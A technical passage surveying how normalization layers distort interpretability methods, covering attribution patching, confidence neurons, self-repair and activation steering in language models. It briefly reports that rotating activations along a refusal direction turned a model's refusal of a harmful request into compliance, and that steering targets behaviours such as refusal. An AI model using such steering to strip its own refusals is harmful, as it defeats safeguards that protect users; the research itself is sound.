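x′ = x + RMSNorm(Attention(x))

This RMSNorm rescales the sum of the heads' outputs before it enters the residual stream. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, overlooked this at first when he attributed OLMo-3-7B's activity along a direction linked to refusing requests. The contributions he computed for all heads, all feed-forward layers and the embedding added up to 3.05 times the true value, when they should have equaled it.

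His software had accepted this result because it only required a ratio of at least 0.90. He now also rejects anything above 1.10. To correct the attributions, he multiplied each component's output by the gain that the layer had applied in that run,

g = γ / √(mean(x²) + ε)

where x is the layer's whole output before normalization and ε is a tiny constant. The ratio became 0.9999, and the share of the feed-forward layers rose from 0.23 to 0.384. The evidence comes from one model and one researcher's project, but the arithmetic applies to any model with this design. The same design also weakens claims about single neurons. As *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out, a feed-forward layer with normalization at its end does not add its neurons' output vectors to the stream in proportion to the neurons' activations.

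Comparing the sum of the attributions with the true value catches a missing or misplaced normalization. It can't detect the error that Baroni and colleagues measured, because attributions computed with a frozen scale always sum to the true value, even when they mispredict the effect of removing a component.

### The derivative of normalization

Attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing an activation from a gradient, normally does not freeze the scale. The gradient includes the scale's response to small changes. Write RMSNorm with gains of 1 as x / s(x), where s(x)² = ‖x‖² / d. The gradient of s is x / (d s), and the product rule gives the derivative

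J = I/s − x xᵀ / (d s³) = (1/s) · (I − x xᵀ / ‖x‖²)

where I is the identity matrix. The bracket removes from any vector its part along x and keeps the rest, so J x = 0. This must be so, because doubling x doesn't change the output. For LayerNorm the same formula holds with σ as the scale, once the mean is gone from x.

The three methods give different answers for the two components of (3, 4). Each cell lists the effect on both normalized coordinates.

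| Method | Component (3, 0) | Component (0, 4) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen scale | (0.849, 0) | (0, 1.131) | (0.849, 1.131) |
| Actual removal | (0.849, −0.283) | (−0.566, 1.131) | (0.283, 0.849) |
| Gradient times component | (0.543, −0.407) | (−0.543, 0.407) | (0, 0) |

The gradient correctly gives the first component a negative effect on the second coordinate, but it overstates this effect and understates the effect on the first coordinate. Its attributions sum to zero because the components add up to x and J x is zero.

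The problem is worst when the analyst replaces the whole stream at some token, as in residual-stream patching. Suppose a patch replaces (3, 4) with (−4, 3), which has the same length but points in a perpendicular direction. The normalized vector changes from (0.849, 1.131) to (−1.131, 0.849). The gradient approximation gives (−0.283, 1.980), which is the sum of the old and new normalized vectors. It adds the new direction without removing the old one, because removing it requires moving along the original vector, and the derivative in that direction is zero. Baroni and colleagues report that Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for this reason.

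A frozen scale would have given the exact answer here, since both vectors have the same length, but it is not always better. Let ρ be the length of the new vector divided by the length of the old one, and θ the angle between them. Comparing the two errors in the normalized vector shows that freezing is more accurate if

|ρ − 1| < (1 − cos θ) / |cos θ|

If the cosine similarity cos θ is 0.5, freezing is better when the new vector is less than twice as long as the old one. If it is 0.99, the lengths have to agree to within 1 percent. The geometric analysis in *AtP* (2024) likewise finds that freezing helps when the two vectors have the same length, and nearly always when their cosine similarity is below one half, but mostly hurts when they are close together. That analysis includes no experiments, so it does not show which case is typical of real prompts.

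### Attribution patching without LayerNorm

If the vanishing derivative were the main source of error, attribution patching should work better in a model without normalization. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts that require the model to identify an indirect object, such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the station. Tom gave a book to", which should be completed with "Anna". They paired each prompt with versions with the names in other orders. They patched the residual stream before every block of GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching is known to do badly, and compared the estimates with the results of real activation patching.

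Each layer's score is the sum of absolute errors over all token positions in the ordinarily fine-tuned model, minus the same sum for the LN-free model. A positive score means that removing LayerNorm reduced the error. The average over layers was −0.026 with a standard deviation of 0.082, so there was no improvement.

Baroni and colleagues conclude that the limits of attribution patching probably come from nonlinear operations other than LN. This is reasonable, but the test covers only one small model and one task. It also compares two different models, and fine-tuning may have made the rest of the LN-free model less linear as it adapted to the loss of normalization.

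The attention softmax is one possible source of the remaining error. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which two tokens each get half of a head's attention and have the same value vector. Lowering either token's attention score leaves the output unchanged, because softmax shifts the weight to the other token. The gradient for both scores is therefore zero, although lowering both at once would change the output. Edin and colleagues found cases close to this in every input they examined, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

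Products cause a second error. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and both depend on the stream. In an example by Edin and colleagues, the stream is the single number 3, the query weight is 4 and the key weight is 5, so the score is 12 · 15 = 180. Setting the stream to zero lowers the score by 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360 because it counts the stream once through the query and once through the key.

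### Treating the scale as constant on the backward pass

Relevance propagation handles all of these operations with special rules. It passes a score back through the network from an output, and each layer must distribute the score it receives among its inputs without changing the total. An ordinary gradient breaks this requirement at a normalization layer, as the zeros in the last row of the table of methods show. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, call this "relevance collapse" and prevent it by treating the scale as a constant during the backward pass. In code, this means computing no gradient for the denominator. The forward pass stays the same.

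Relevance patching is attribution patching with the gradient replaced by coefficients from the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation. It holds the normalization scale and the attention weights constant, treats a feed-forward layer's nonlinearity as multiplication by a constant, and halves the score where two activations are multiplied. It takes as much compute as attribution patching.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching with activation patching on 100 indirect-object prompts in eight models. For the feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. The improvement was also large for the residual stream but smaller for attention outputs. The experiment changed all the rules together, so it does not show how much of the improvement comes from holding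 the normalization scale constant.

Edin and colleagues isolated the effect of this rule. Their method keeps the scale constant in the backward pass, halves gradients at products (a step taken from AttnLRP, an earlier relevance-propagation method), and recomputes the softmax gradient as though attention were more evenly spread. They left out one change at a time and attributed the outputs of five models to input tokens on six datasets. They scored the attributions on comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's prediction suffers when the highest-ranked tokens are missing (higher is better), and sufficiency, which measures how much it suffers when only those tokens remain (lower is better).

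In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, letting the scale vary lowered comprehensiveness on a set of yes-or-no questions from 0.69 to 0.36 and raised sufficiency from 0.22 to 0.57. Most other combinations of model and dataset also got worse. Qwen-2.5 3B was an exception, with equal or higher comprehensiveness on all six datasets when the scale varied, but its sufficiency was worse on five. These results are for input tokens. Edin and colleagues expect but do not show that the benefit of each individual change carries over to heads and layers.

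These results seem to conflict with the null result in the LN-free model. One possible explanation is that the errors interact. Edin and colleagues report that keeping the scale constant and halving the gradients at products together help considerably more than either change alone, so correcting normalization may achieve little while the other errors remain. The tests also have different targets, and the right one depends on the question. Baroni and colleagues tried to match the effect of replacing one activation, including every change in scale. Edin and colleagues want to measure the effect of removing several interacting parts together, and they regard the rescaling that follows a single removal as compensation that hides a component's importance.

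### Attribution graphs and what freezing leaves out

Attribution graphs, introduced by Ameisen and colleagues in 2025, apply frozen normalization to the whole network. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes the core of the method as a local replacement model, a simplified copy of the network for one prompt. Transcoders, trained substitutes whose units are meant to be easier to interpret, replace the feed-forward layers. The method then fixes attention patterns and normalization terms at their values on the prompt (*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, 2026). The resulting model is linear in the units' activations, so an analyst can split the chosen logit into additive contributions and draw an arrow for each.

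In such a graph, a unit that writes (3, 0) has no direct arrow to a unit that reads only the second coordinate, although removing the first unit would change the second unit's input. Components that act mainly by changing the scale will therefore look unimportant. The graph also omits every influence on where a head attends, because the attention patterns are fixed too.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives an idea of the size of this omission in GPT-2 Small. Some of the model's heads copy the correct name to the output, and when an experimenter disables them, backup heads increase their own contribution. When the researchers disabled the copying heads but kept every normalization scale at its value from the intact run, the backups retained 81 percent of this increase (0.062 instead of 0.076), so roughly a fifth of the response depended on changes in the scales.

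Freezing also made the backups easier to find. The average growth over all other heads went from about zero to −0.030, so the changing scales had been masking a decline. The score for telling backups from other heads (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) rose from 0.941 to 0.983. In this case the frozen scale removed a real effect spread across many heads and left the specific one mostly intact, which suits a search for a circuit. It would be the wrong choice for predicting the model's output after the heads are disabled.

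The general safeguard is to test a graph's predictions on the unmodified model, because a graph can be consistent on the linearized model and still mispredict the original. *DifFRACT* (2026) does this for the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell]. It disables one source at a time in the original model and compares the change in each target with the influence that the graph assigned, judging the match by correlation rather than absolute agreement. Such a test can show that a graph ranks influences correctly, but not that their sizes are right. It also doesn't separate the error due to normalization from the errors due to fixed attention patterns and the transcoders.

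## Components that act by changing the normalization scale

Direct logit attribution gives a score of zero to any component whose output is perpendicular to the unembedding vectors of all tokens. Such a component can still change the model's probabilities by making the residual stream longer. The final normalization then divides everything by a larger number, which shrinks all logits by the same factor and makes the prediction less confident. Several families of models contain neurons that work this way. If disabling a component lowers the scale, the other components' contributions to the logits grow, which can hide part of the damage.

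### How a larger scale lowers confidence

Suppose three candidate tokens have logits of 6, 3 and 0, excluding the offsets, which normalization does not divide. If a neuron writes a vector that the unembedding matrix maps to zero but that increases the normalization scale by half, the logits shrink by a third, to 4, 2 and 0.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
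|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 95.0% | 4 | 86.7% |
| B | 3 | 4.7% | 2 | 11.7% |
| C | 0 | 0.2% | 0 | 1.6% |

The ranking stays the same, but the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread, rises from 0.21 to 0.44 nats. If A is the correct token, the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.14. If C is correct, the loss falls from 6.05 to 4.14. The larger scale therefore works as a hedge, which lowers the average loss if the model is wrong more often than its original probabilities imply.

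A perpendicular vector has to be long to have this effect. If the stream has a length of 100, a perpendicular vector of length 10 raises the scale by only 0.5 percent, and raising it by half takes a vector of length 112. A neuron's output changes the scale more if the stream already has a component in the direction the neuron writes to. If that component is 60, adding 10 to it raises the scale by 6.3 percent, and subtracting 10 lowers the scale by 5.7 percent.

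### Confidence neurons

In 2023, Katz and Belinkov described neurons in GPT-2 models that have unusually long output vectors but hardly affect the logits directly. This was puzzling because weight decay penalizes long vectors, so training should shrink them unless they are useful. Gurnee and colleagues later rediscovered these neurons and named them entropy neurons, also known as confidence neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explained how they act.

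They looked for neurons in the last feed-forward layer that combine a long output vector o with a low logit variance,

LogitVar(o) = variance over all tokens t of (o · w_t) / (‖o‖ ‖w_t‖)

where w_t is the column of the folded unembedding matrix that belongs to token t. A neuron that favours some tokens over others has a high variance. A neuron that pushes all logits about equally has a low one, and softmax cancels a constant added to every logit. In GPT-2 Small, they selected six neurons by this test.

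These neurons can write long vectors without affecting the logits because the unembedding matrix barely responds to some directions. A singular value decomposition, which sorts directions by how strongly a matrix amplifies them, showed that GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix shrinks the weakest dozen or so of the stream's 768 directions almost to zero. The confidence neurons write almost exclusively to these directions, which form an effective null space. LLaMA2-7B has a similar group of neurons that write mostly to the weakest 40 of its 4,096 directions. Stolfo and colleagues note that Cancedda had linked such directions to attention sinks.

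To test whether the neurons act through the scale, they replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the data, which is called mean ablation, and measured the average absolute change in loss over 25,600 tokens. They did this once with the final scale free to change and once with the scale held at its original value. If T is the change with a free scale and F the change with a fixed scale, then 1 − F/T is the share of the neuron's effect that depends on the scale. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, T and F did not differ significantly. For the confidence neurons, F was much smaller than T, in some cases only a small fraction of it. (The paper calls F the direct effect, whereas the direct effect that Baroni and colleagues use includes the change in scale.)

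The share that depends on the scale was about 80 percent in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and Phi-2 but only about 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training settings explain the gap. They found that dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training, leads to a larger null space, but they did not study the causes of the gap in detail.

Models can also adjust their confidence without changing the normalization scale. In Pythia-410M, the same researchers found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training data. This moves the prediction towards or away from a guess based on frequency alone. Direct logit attribution can detect these neurons because they act on the logits directly.

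Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, one of the model's strongest confidence neurons, slightly raises the loss when the model's top prediction is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduced the resulting loss.

Repeated text shows the neuron's place in a circuit most clearly. Stolfo and colleagues took 100 tokens of web text and repeated them, so that induction heads could predict the second half by copying from the first. When they capped the neuron's activation in the second half at its average from the first half, the output entropy fell by up to 70 percent. When they forced the three strongest induction heads to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation dropped almost to its level in the first half. The induction heads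 therefore activate a neuron that limits the confidence they create. An analyst who freezes the final scale would find the heads and the neuron's response to them but miss most of the neuron's effect on the output.

### The same neurons in a model without normalization

If confidence neurons act by changing the scale, they should have no effect in an LN-free model. Baroni and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Medium. The same three neurons, 1083, 1108 and 3144, had the highest ratios of output vector length to logit variance in the original model, an ordinarily fine-tuned copy and the LN-free model. Mean-ablating each neuron on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens changed the loss in the original model, most for neuron 3144. The changes were smaller in the fine-tuned copy and absent in the LN-free model.

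Ablating all three neurons at once in the original model lowered the entropy by over 3 percent but changed the loss by only 0.1 percent. In the model without layer normalization, the ablation changed neither.

Part of this result follows from the LN-free model's linear final layer, which prevents a vector in the null space of the unembedding from affecting the logits. The experiment also shows that the neurons did not develop another route to the output during fine-tuning, although they kept their long output vectors and the null space remained. It also confirms that their direct effect on the logits is negligible in this model, which the 40 percent figure for Pythia and Gemma did not guarantee.

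### Calibration of LN-free models

The LN-free models are overconfident. Removing LN from GPT-2 Medium lowered its average output entropy from 2.86 to 2.53. Lower entropy is harmless if the model is also right more often, so Baroni and colleagues computed the expected calibration error, the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, if a model assigns 80 percent probability to its top token in a group of predictions and is right in 75 percent of them, the gap for that group is 0.05.

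The LN-free GPT-2 Medium had a calibration error of 0.034. For the original model, the preprint lists 0.0019, with a confidence interval from 0.018 to 0.020. Because 0.0019 lies outside that interval, it is probably a misprint for 0.019, which would also be close to the 0.022 reported for the original GPT-2 XL. If so, removing normalization raised the error by a factor of about 1.8 instead of 18.

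Losing the confidence neurons explains only part of the overconfidence. Ablating the top three in the original GPT-2 Medium lowers its entropy by about 0.09, while the LN-free model's entropy is 0.33 lower. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three neurons of the ordinarily fine-tuned model brings its entropy to the LN-free model's level, about 2.785, but their losses still differ by 0.06. Baroni and colleagues suggest that without normalization, the other layers also have to handle inputs that vary more in size, which may make their confidence less reliable.

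In GPT-2 XL, the difference was much smaller. The calibration error rose from 0.022 to 0.025, and the entropy fell from 2.396 to 2.381. The ordinarily fine-tuned copy had an even lower entropy, 2.358, but a calibration error of 0.022. Baroni and colleagues describe the confidence neurons in this model as an exception because ablating the top three made the original model more confident. But ablation also lowered entropy in GPT-2 Medium, which means higher confidence there too, so it is unclear from the paper whether the neurons in GPT-2 XL behave differently.

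These averages come from filtered text and do not reflect rare, extreme failures. On 10,000 unfiltered passages from The Pile, a mixed collection of texts, the LN-free GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, although the medians were 1.09 and 1.01. Three passages caused the high average. In each, the failure began at a token or combination of tokens that did not occur in the fine-tuning data, such as a tab after a line break, and the loss on single tokens was as high as 5 million. Normalization prevents such losses because a normalized vector has a length of at most √d, so apart from the offset, no logit can exceed √d times the length of its unembedding vector. Without normalization, the logits can grow with the residual stream.

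### Self-repair through the scale

When an experimenter ablates a component, the rest of the model often makes up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) reports that ablating one attention layer makes another compensate, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout might otherwise have explained the effect, since it trains a model to cope with missing parts.

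Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on general text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, which is called resample ablation, and defined

self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's DLA)

In the previous section's example, a head had a DLA of 0.5, but removing it cost only 0.3 because the scale fell. By this definition, the self-repair is 0.2, although no later component responded to the removal. The previous section's formula covers only removal. Rushing and Nanda derive the version for a head whose output is replaced and goes straight to the final normalization. With s and s′ as the scales before and after the ablation,

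change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) · logit + (s/s′) · (change in DLA)

The first term is positive if the scale falls and the logit is positive. When s/s′ is 1.02, a gap of 10 between two logits grows by 0.2. For comparison, a head's DLA already counts as large if it exceeds 1.

The scale usually falls because a head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, especially when the head and other components all promote the correct token. The replacement is unlikely to point that way. Rushing and Nanda tested this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2 percent of tokens where its DLA was highest. The ratio s/s′ was above 1 on 91 percent of these tokens with resample ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation, and all of them with zero ablation, which replaces the output with zeros.

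In Pythia, the attention and feed-forward layers of a block read the same input, so self-repair of a head in the last block can come only from the final normalization's scale. Zero-ablating one such head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been promoting that token.

Across models and layers, the scale made up for about 30 percent of a head's DLA on average. In their introduction, Rushing and Nanda instead attribute "possibly 30%" of self-repair to the scale, which is a different quantity. If a head's DLA is 1.0 and the scale contributes 0.3 of a total self-repair of 0.6, the scale makes up for 30 percent of the DLA but accounts for 50 percent of the self-repair. The measurement roughly supports the first claim, not the second. Rushing and Nanda used the 2 percent of tokens with the highest DLA for each head and capped the share at each token between 0 and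 100 percent, because the uncapped ratios were too extreme to interpret. They recommend treating the number as a sign that the effect exists rather than as a precise estimate.

Much of the remaining self-repair comes from feed-forward neurons that normally cancel part of a head's contribution. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, and the logit falls by only 0.3. In LLaMA-7B, the top compensating neuron made up for at least 10 percent of one head's DLA in over 40 percent of the cases examined. The responsible neurons differ between prompts, and the total self-repair varies widely from token to token. Sometimes the ablated model predicts the correct token more strongly than the intact model does.

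### Interpreting frozen scales and ablations

Freezing the scale removes most of a confidence neuron's effect, which is a mistake when studying what the neuron does. When ablating an attention head, freezing the scale removes a rescaling that would otherwise make the head look less important. Since both cases can occur in one circuit, it is safer to run each ablation twice, once with the scale free and once with it frozen. If the effect is larger with the scale free, the component acts partly through the scale, and if it is smaller, rescaling hides part of the component's contribution.

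A run in which the scale is free to change correctly predicts the damaged model's output, but a small drop doesn't by itself show that another head took over. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the scale or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream the most. They are less worried about circuit searches, because a few components matter far more than the rest and stand out even if their effects are underestimated. However, components near the cut-off may be wrongly included or left out.

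The size of the effect also depends on the output metric. In the three-token example, the larger scale left the top token unchanged, reduced the logit difference between A and B from 3 to 2, and lowered A's probability by 8 percentage points. A test of top-token accuracy alone would show no effect from a confidence neuron.

An analyst who wants to keep the additive bookkeeping of frozen normalization can attribute the scale separately. For RMSNorm, with r as the final stream and c₁, c₂, … as the components' outputs,

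s² = (r · c₁ + r · c₂ + …) / d

For the stream (3, 4), the component (3, 0) contributes 4.5 and (0, 4) contributes 8, which add up to the squared scale, s² = 12.5. For LayerNorm, the formula holds after subtracting the mean from each vector. A component with a large share of s² and a DLA near zero may act through the scale. Ablation is still needed to confirm this, because a component that writes the same long vector at every token contributes to s² without adjusting the model's confidence in response to the text.

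## Patching and steering activations that will be normalized

A confidence neuron changes the normalization scale by making the residual stream longer. An experimenter who adds a vector to the stream also changes the scale, intentionally or not, because the scale is computed from the edited stream. The stream is divided by this scale before it enters the next layer, so how much of a steering vector or patch reaches that layer depends on the edit's length, its angle to the existing activation, and whatever else the token's vector contains.

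### What the next normalization does to an edit

Suppose the residual stream has 1,000 coordinates, each with an absolute value of 1. The vector x then has a length of √1000, about 31.6, and a scale of 1, so RMSNorm with gains of 1 leaves it unchanged. An experimenter adds a vector v at right angles to x. The squared lengths of perpendicular vectors add up, so the new scale is

s = √((1000 + ‖v‖²) / 1000)

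Adding a vector of norm 10 raises the scale to 1.05, so the vector has a norm of about 9.5 after normalization. Adding a vector of norm 100 raises the scale to 3.3, which reduces the vector's norm to about 30 and shrinks every original entry to about 30 percent of its size. If one coordinate of x is 100 instead of 1, the scale is already 3.3 before the edit, and normalization reduces the vector of norm 10 to a norm of about 3.

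The table extends this to other strengths. "Content left" is the size of the original entries on arrival, as a share of their size without the edit.

| Norm of v | Ordinary token: norm on arrival | Ordinary token: content left | Token with a coordinate of 100: norm on arrival | Token with a coordinate of 100: content left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 95% | 3.0 | over 99% |
| 30 | 21.8 | 73% | 8.7 | 96% |
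| 100 | 30.2 | 30% | 21.8 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 3% | 31.5 | 10% |

After normalization, an edit's norm cannot exceed 31.6, so its effect saturates. At an ordinary token, raising the norm of v from 100 to 1,000 increases the edit's normalized size by only 5 percent but removes nine tenths of the original content that remained at 100.

In practice, edits are rarely exactly perpendicular to the activation, so the squared length after adding v to x is generally ‖x‖² + 2x·v + ‖v‖². If v points the same way as x, it only lengthens x, and after normalization the next layer receives the same input as before. If v points the opposite way, it cancels part of x, and normalization then enlarges everything else in the stream.

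### Very large edits erase the prompt

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that if αv is added to the stream at every token, the logits no longer depend on the prompt in the limit of large α. Each later layer reads a normalized input, so its output stays bounded while αv keeps growing. In the limit, only the direction of v is left after the final normalization, and the logits approach the unembedding of the normalized v.

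The loss should therefore level off at high strengths, and it did when the researchers steered eleven language models and measured the loss on a million tokens of web text. With α = 200 and a steering vector for joy, the most likely next tokens included "happiness" and "laughter". At some layers and strengths, punctuation became the most likely token instead, and the output degenerated. A loss curve that flattens at high strength does not show that the model still works well after the edit, because the curve also flattens when the output no longer depends on the input.

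Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive that the loss rises in proportion to α² when the steering strength α is small, so doubling α quadruples the increase. The linear term is zero because they assume a model that fits its training data perfectly, which puts the loss at a minimum when α = 0. Their derivation uses a simplified model without normalization, but the loss of the eleven real models was also U-shaped around α = 0.

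Editing a single coordinate produces the same convergence. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) multiplied one coordinate of an attention head's output in LLaMA2-7B-Chat by factors from 10 to 100,000. As the factor grew, the next-token distribution approached a fixed one, and two coordinates led to different distributions.

### Setting the strength relative to the activation

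Experimenters often report a steering strength as a bare coefficient, such as α = 5, which means little without the size of the stream at that depth. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, found that activation norms grow roughly exponentially across the layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If the ordinary entries in the running example are 3 instead of 1 at a later layer, the vector of norm 10 has a norm of 3.3 after normalization instead of 9.5. Norms also grow with model size, according to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real* (2026), so a coefficient that works in a small model can do almost nothing in a larger one.

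Steering vectors also vary in length. Researchers usually compute one by averaging the activation differences between pairs of contrasting examples, and differences that point in different directions partly cancel. For example, (8, 6) and (8, −6) each have a norm of 10, but their average, (8, 0), has a norm of 8. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that individual differences have similar norms across datasets, while the norms of the resulting steering vectors differ widely because of this cancellation. The same coefficient therefore produces edits of different sizes for different behaviours.

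Expressing the edit as a fraction c of the stream's norm solves both problems. For a perpendicular edit, the vector then arrives with a norm of

√d · c / √(1 + c²)

where d is the number of coordinates. With c = 0.2 and d = 1,000, this is 6.2 at every layer, whatever the size of the stream.

In *How Far Can You Steer*, Raj (2026) calls this fraction the relative dose and defines it as the norm of the added vector divided by the mean norm of the stream at that layer. He steered four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters towards or away from seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal. For each behaviour, he picked the layer by its effect on the behaviour. He then chose the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on three standard tests by more than a set limit, and checked it on new data. With a limit of 3 percentage points, 40 of 55 interventions kept both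 the behavioural effect and the accuracy on the new data. With a limit of 1 point, only 9 of 24 did, although Raj notes that his cautious confidence bounds may explain some of these failures.

Even the interventions that met the 3-point budget raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.6 percent on average. The increase in loss closely followed the relative dose (rank correlation 0.82). The behavioural effect also needed the right direction. Learned directions shifted the probability of the targeted answer by 12 percentage points on average, while random directions of the same norm barely changed the behaviours.

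Scaling a steering dose to the size of the residual stream does not make its effect equal across layers. Raj applied a relative dose of 0.2 at seven depths and measured how steering one behaviour affected the others. The average effect was 0.036 at 42 percent of the model's depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six. Experimenters still have to search for the layer to steer.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the steering strength at which the output visibly degenerates and searching only below it. Within that range, the experimenter picks the strength that expresses the concept most strongly while keeping the increase in loss under a limit.

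### Restoring the original norm

A common correction rescales the edited activation to its original length. In the running example, it shrinks the edited vector from 104.9 back to 31.6 after an edit of norm 100. In a pre-norm model, rescaling doesn't change the next layer's normalized input, because RMSNorm removes any difference in length. But it gives later layers more influence over the edited activation, because they add their outputs to a shorter stream. An output of norm 10 at right angles to the stream turns it by 5 degrees if the stream has a length of 104.9, and by 18 degrees if the length is 31.6.

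Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied whether this helps in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They steered at 75 percent of each model's depth, using directions for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They controlled the norm and the angle separately, setting the angle through γ, the cosine between the steered activation and the steering direction. In the running example, vectors of norm 10 and 100 correspond to γ of 0.30 and 0.95.

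Classifiers trained on normalized activations recognized the concepts about as well as classifiers trained on raw ones, while classifiers given only the norm did little better than chance. This supports steering by direction, but keeping the norm fixed did not make steering reliably more stable. When Aparin and Gaintseva added the same vector at every token, rescaling to the original norm made almost no difference. Turning every activation by a fixed angle also preserved the norm, but at high strengths it raised perplexity far more than adding the vector did.

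They also compared two ways of giving every token the same γ. One restores the original norm, and the other adds enough of the steering vector to reach the target γ and leaves the activation longer. For a perpendicular edit, the length grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 1.05 at γ = 0.3 and 1.4 at γ = 0.7. At high γ, restoring the norm gave much higher perplexity and lower accuracy on a general knowledge test. In a direct test at γ = 0.7, making the activation 1.2 times its original length cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Across the lengths tested, from 0.9 to 1.2 times the original, scores for the steered concepts varied by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

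Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for information besides the steered concept. This is hard to reconcile with normalization, which removes the extra length before the next layer reads the activation. A more likely reason is that later layers' outputs change a longer stream less. If strong steering makes these layers write unusual outputs, those outputs have less influence on a stream that is 20 percent longer. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

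They also don't explain why the norm mattered when every token had the same γ but not when every token received the same vector, since each comparison changes only the length. The first token may be involved. Its activation can have a norm in the thousands, and giving it a γ of 0.7 takes an edit about that long, whereas a fixed vector barely changes its direction. The study also used one layer per model and one way of computing the steering direction, so a length of 1.2 is only a value to try.

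### Rotating the activation

Angular Steering removes the strength coefficient. Vu and Nguyen choose a plane that contains the direction of the behaviour and rotate each activation's component in this plane to a target angle, leaving everything outside the plane unchanged. To find the direction, they subtract the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones at each candidate layer, then pick the resulting direction that is most similar to the others.

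Vu and Nguyen point out that adding a vector before normalization rotates the activation and changes its length, and that normalization then undoes the change in length. In the running example, adding the vector of norm 10 turns the activation by 17.5 degrees, and adding the vector of norm 100 turns it by 72.4 degrees. Subtracting the component along a direction, a common way to remove a behaviour, leaves the activation at 90 degrees to that direction. Rotation can reach any angle, including ones past the opposite of the original direction. In one example from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, increasing the angle changed the response to a harmful request from refusal to compliance and then to a harmless alternative.

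*Angular Steering* recommends rotating activations after each normalization layer. This edit changes what one layer reads but not the residual stream, so the experimenter has to repeat it at every layer. Because no normalization follows before the layer reads the activation, the edit keeps its full size, and so does any change it makes to the activation's length. Adding an orthogonal vector of norm 10 to a normalized activation of length 31.6 gives the layer an input of length 33.2, which cannot occur in an unedited model whose gains are 1. Rotation avoids this by keeping the length at 31.6. *Selective Steering* (2026) argues that the formula used in *Angular Steering* does not preserve the norm, and reports that a true rotation at the same layers and angle steers much more effectively.

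Rotation did less well in a comparison by other researchers, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026), which tested steering methods on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. On expressing a given emotion, Llama-3.1-8B scored 16.5 out of 100 without steering, 58.6 with plain addition of the average difference, and 18.1 with Angular Steering. The other two models showed the same pattern. The scores count only settings at which the text stays fluent and relevant. The researchers tried all methods on the same grid of strengths, which may suit addition better than a method controlled by an angle. They also designed one of the methods tested, which scored higher than all the other steering methods. Still, the results give no reason to expect rotation to work better than addition by default.

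### Tokens with massive activations

In LLaMA2-7B, the first token has a normalization scale of about 47, because two of its coordinates are about 2,600 and 1,500. Normalization shrinks a steering vector of norm 10 at this token to a norm of about 0.2, while the whole normalized input has a norm of 64. Adding the same steering vector to every token therefore leaves this token almost unchanged.

Changing the massive coordinate has a much larger effect, because it rescales everything the next layer reads from that token. Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, measured this in Wan2.1, a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator. They set the massive coordinate of selected tokens to 2.5 times the largest value it had anywhere in the video. In the next block, the attention and feed-forward outputs at those tokens fell to about half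 their usual size. Setting the coordinate to zero raised the outputs to between 1.3 and 1.5 times their usual size. Attention outputs at other tokens also changed, but only by about 10 percent. They probably changed because they draw on the edited tokens. The same arithmetic applies to language models, but these measurements come from video generation.

Scaling each token's edit by that token's norm, as Xenos and colleagues do, gives the edit the same size after normalization at every token. In the running example, the token with a coordinate of 100 has a norm of 104.9, so the scaling that gives an ordinary token an edit of norm 10 gives this one an edit of norm 33. Both edits have a norm of 9.5 after normalization, as intended. But the edit of norm 33 is slightly longer than the token's ordinary content, which has a norm of 31.6, while the edit at an ordinary token is only a third as long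 as the content. The experimenter has to decide whether the edit should be large relative to the layer's whole input or to the token's meaningful content, because one setting can't do both.

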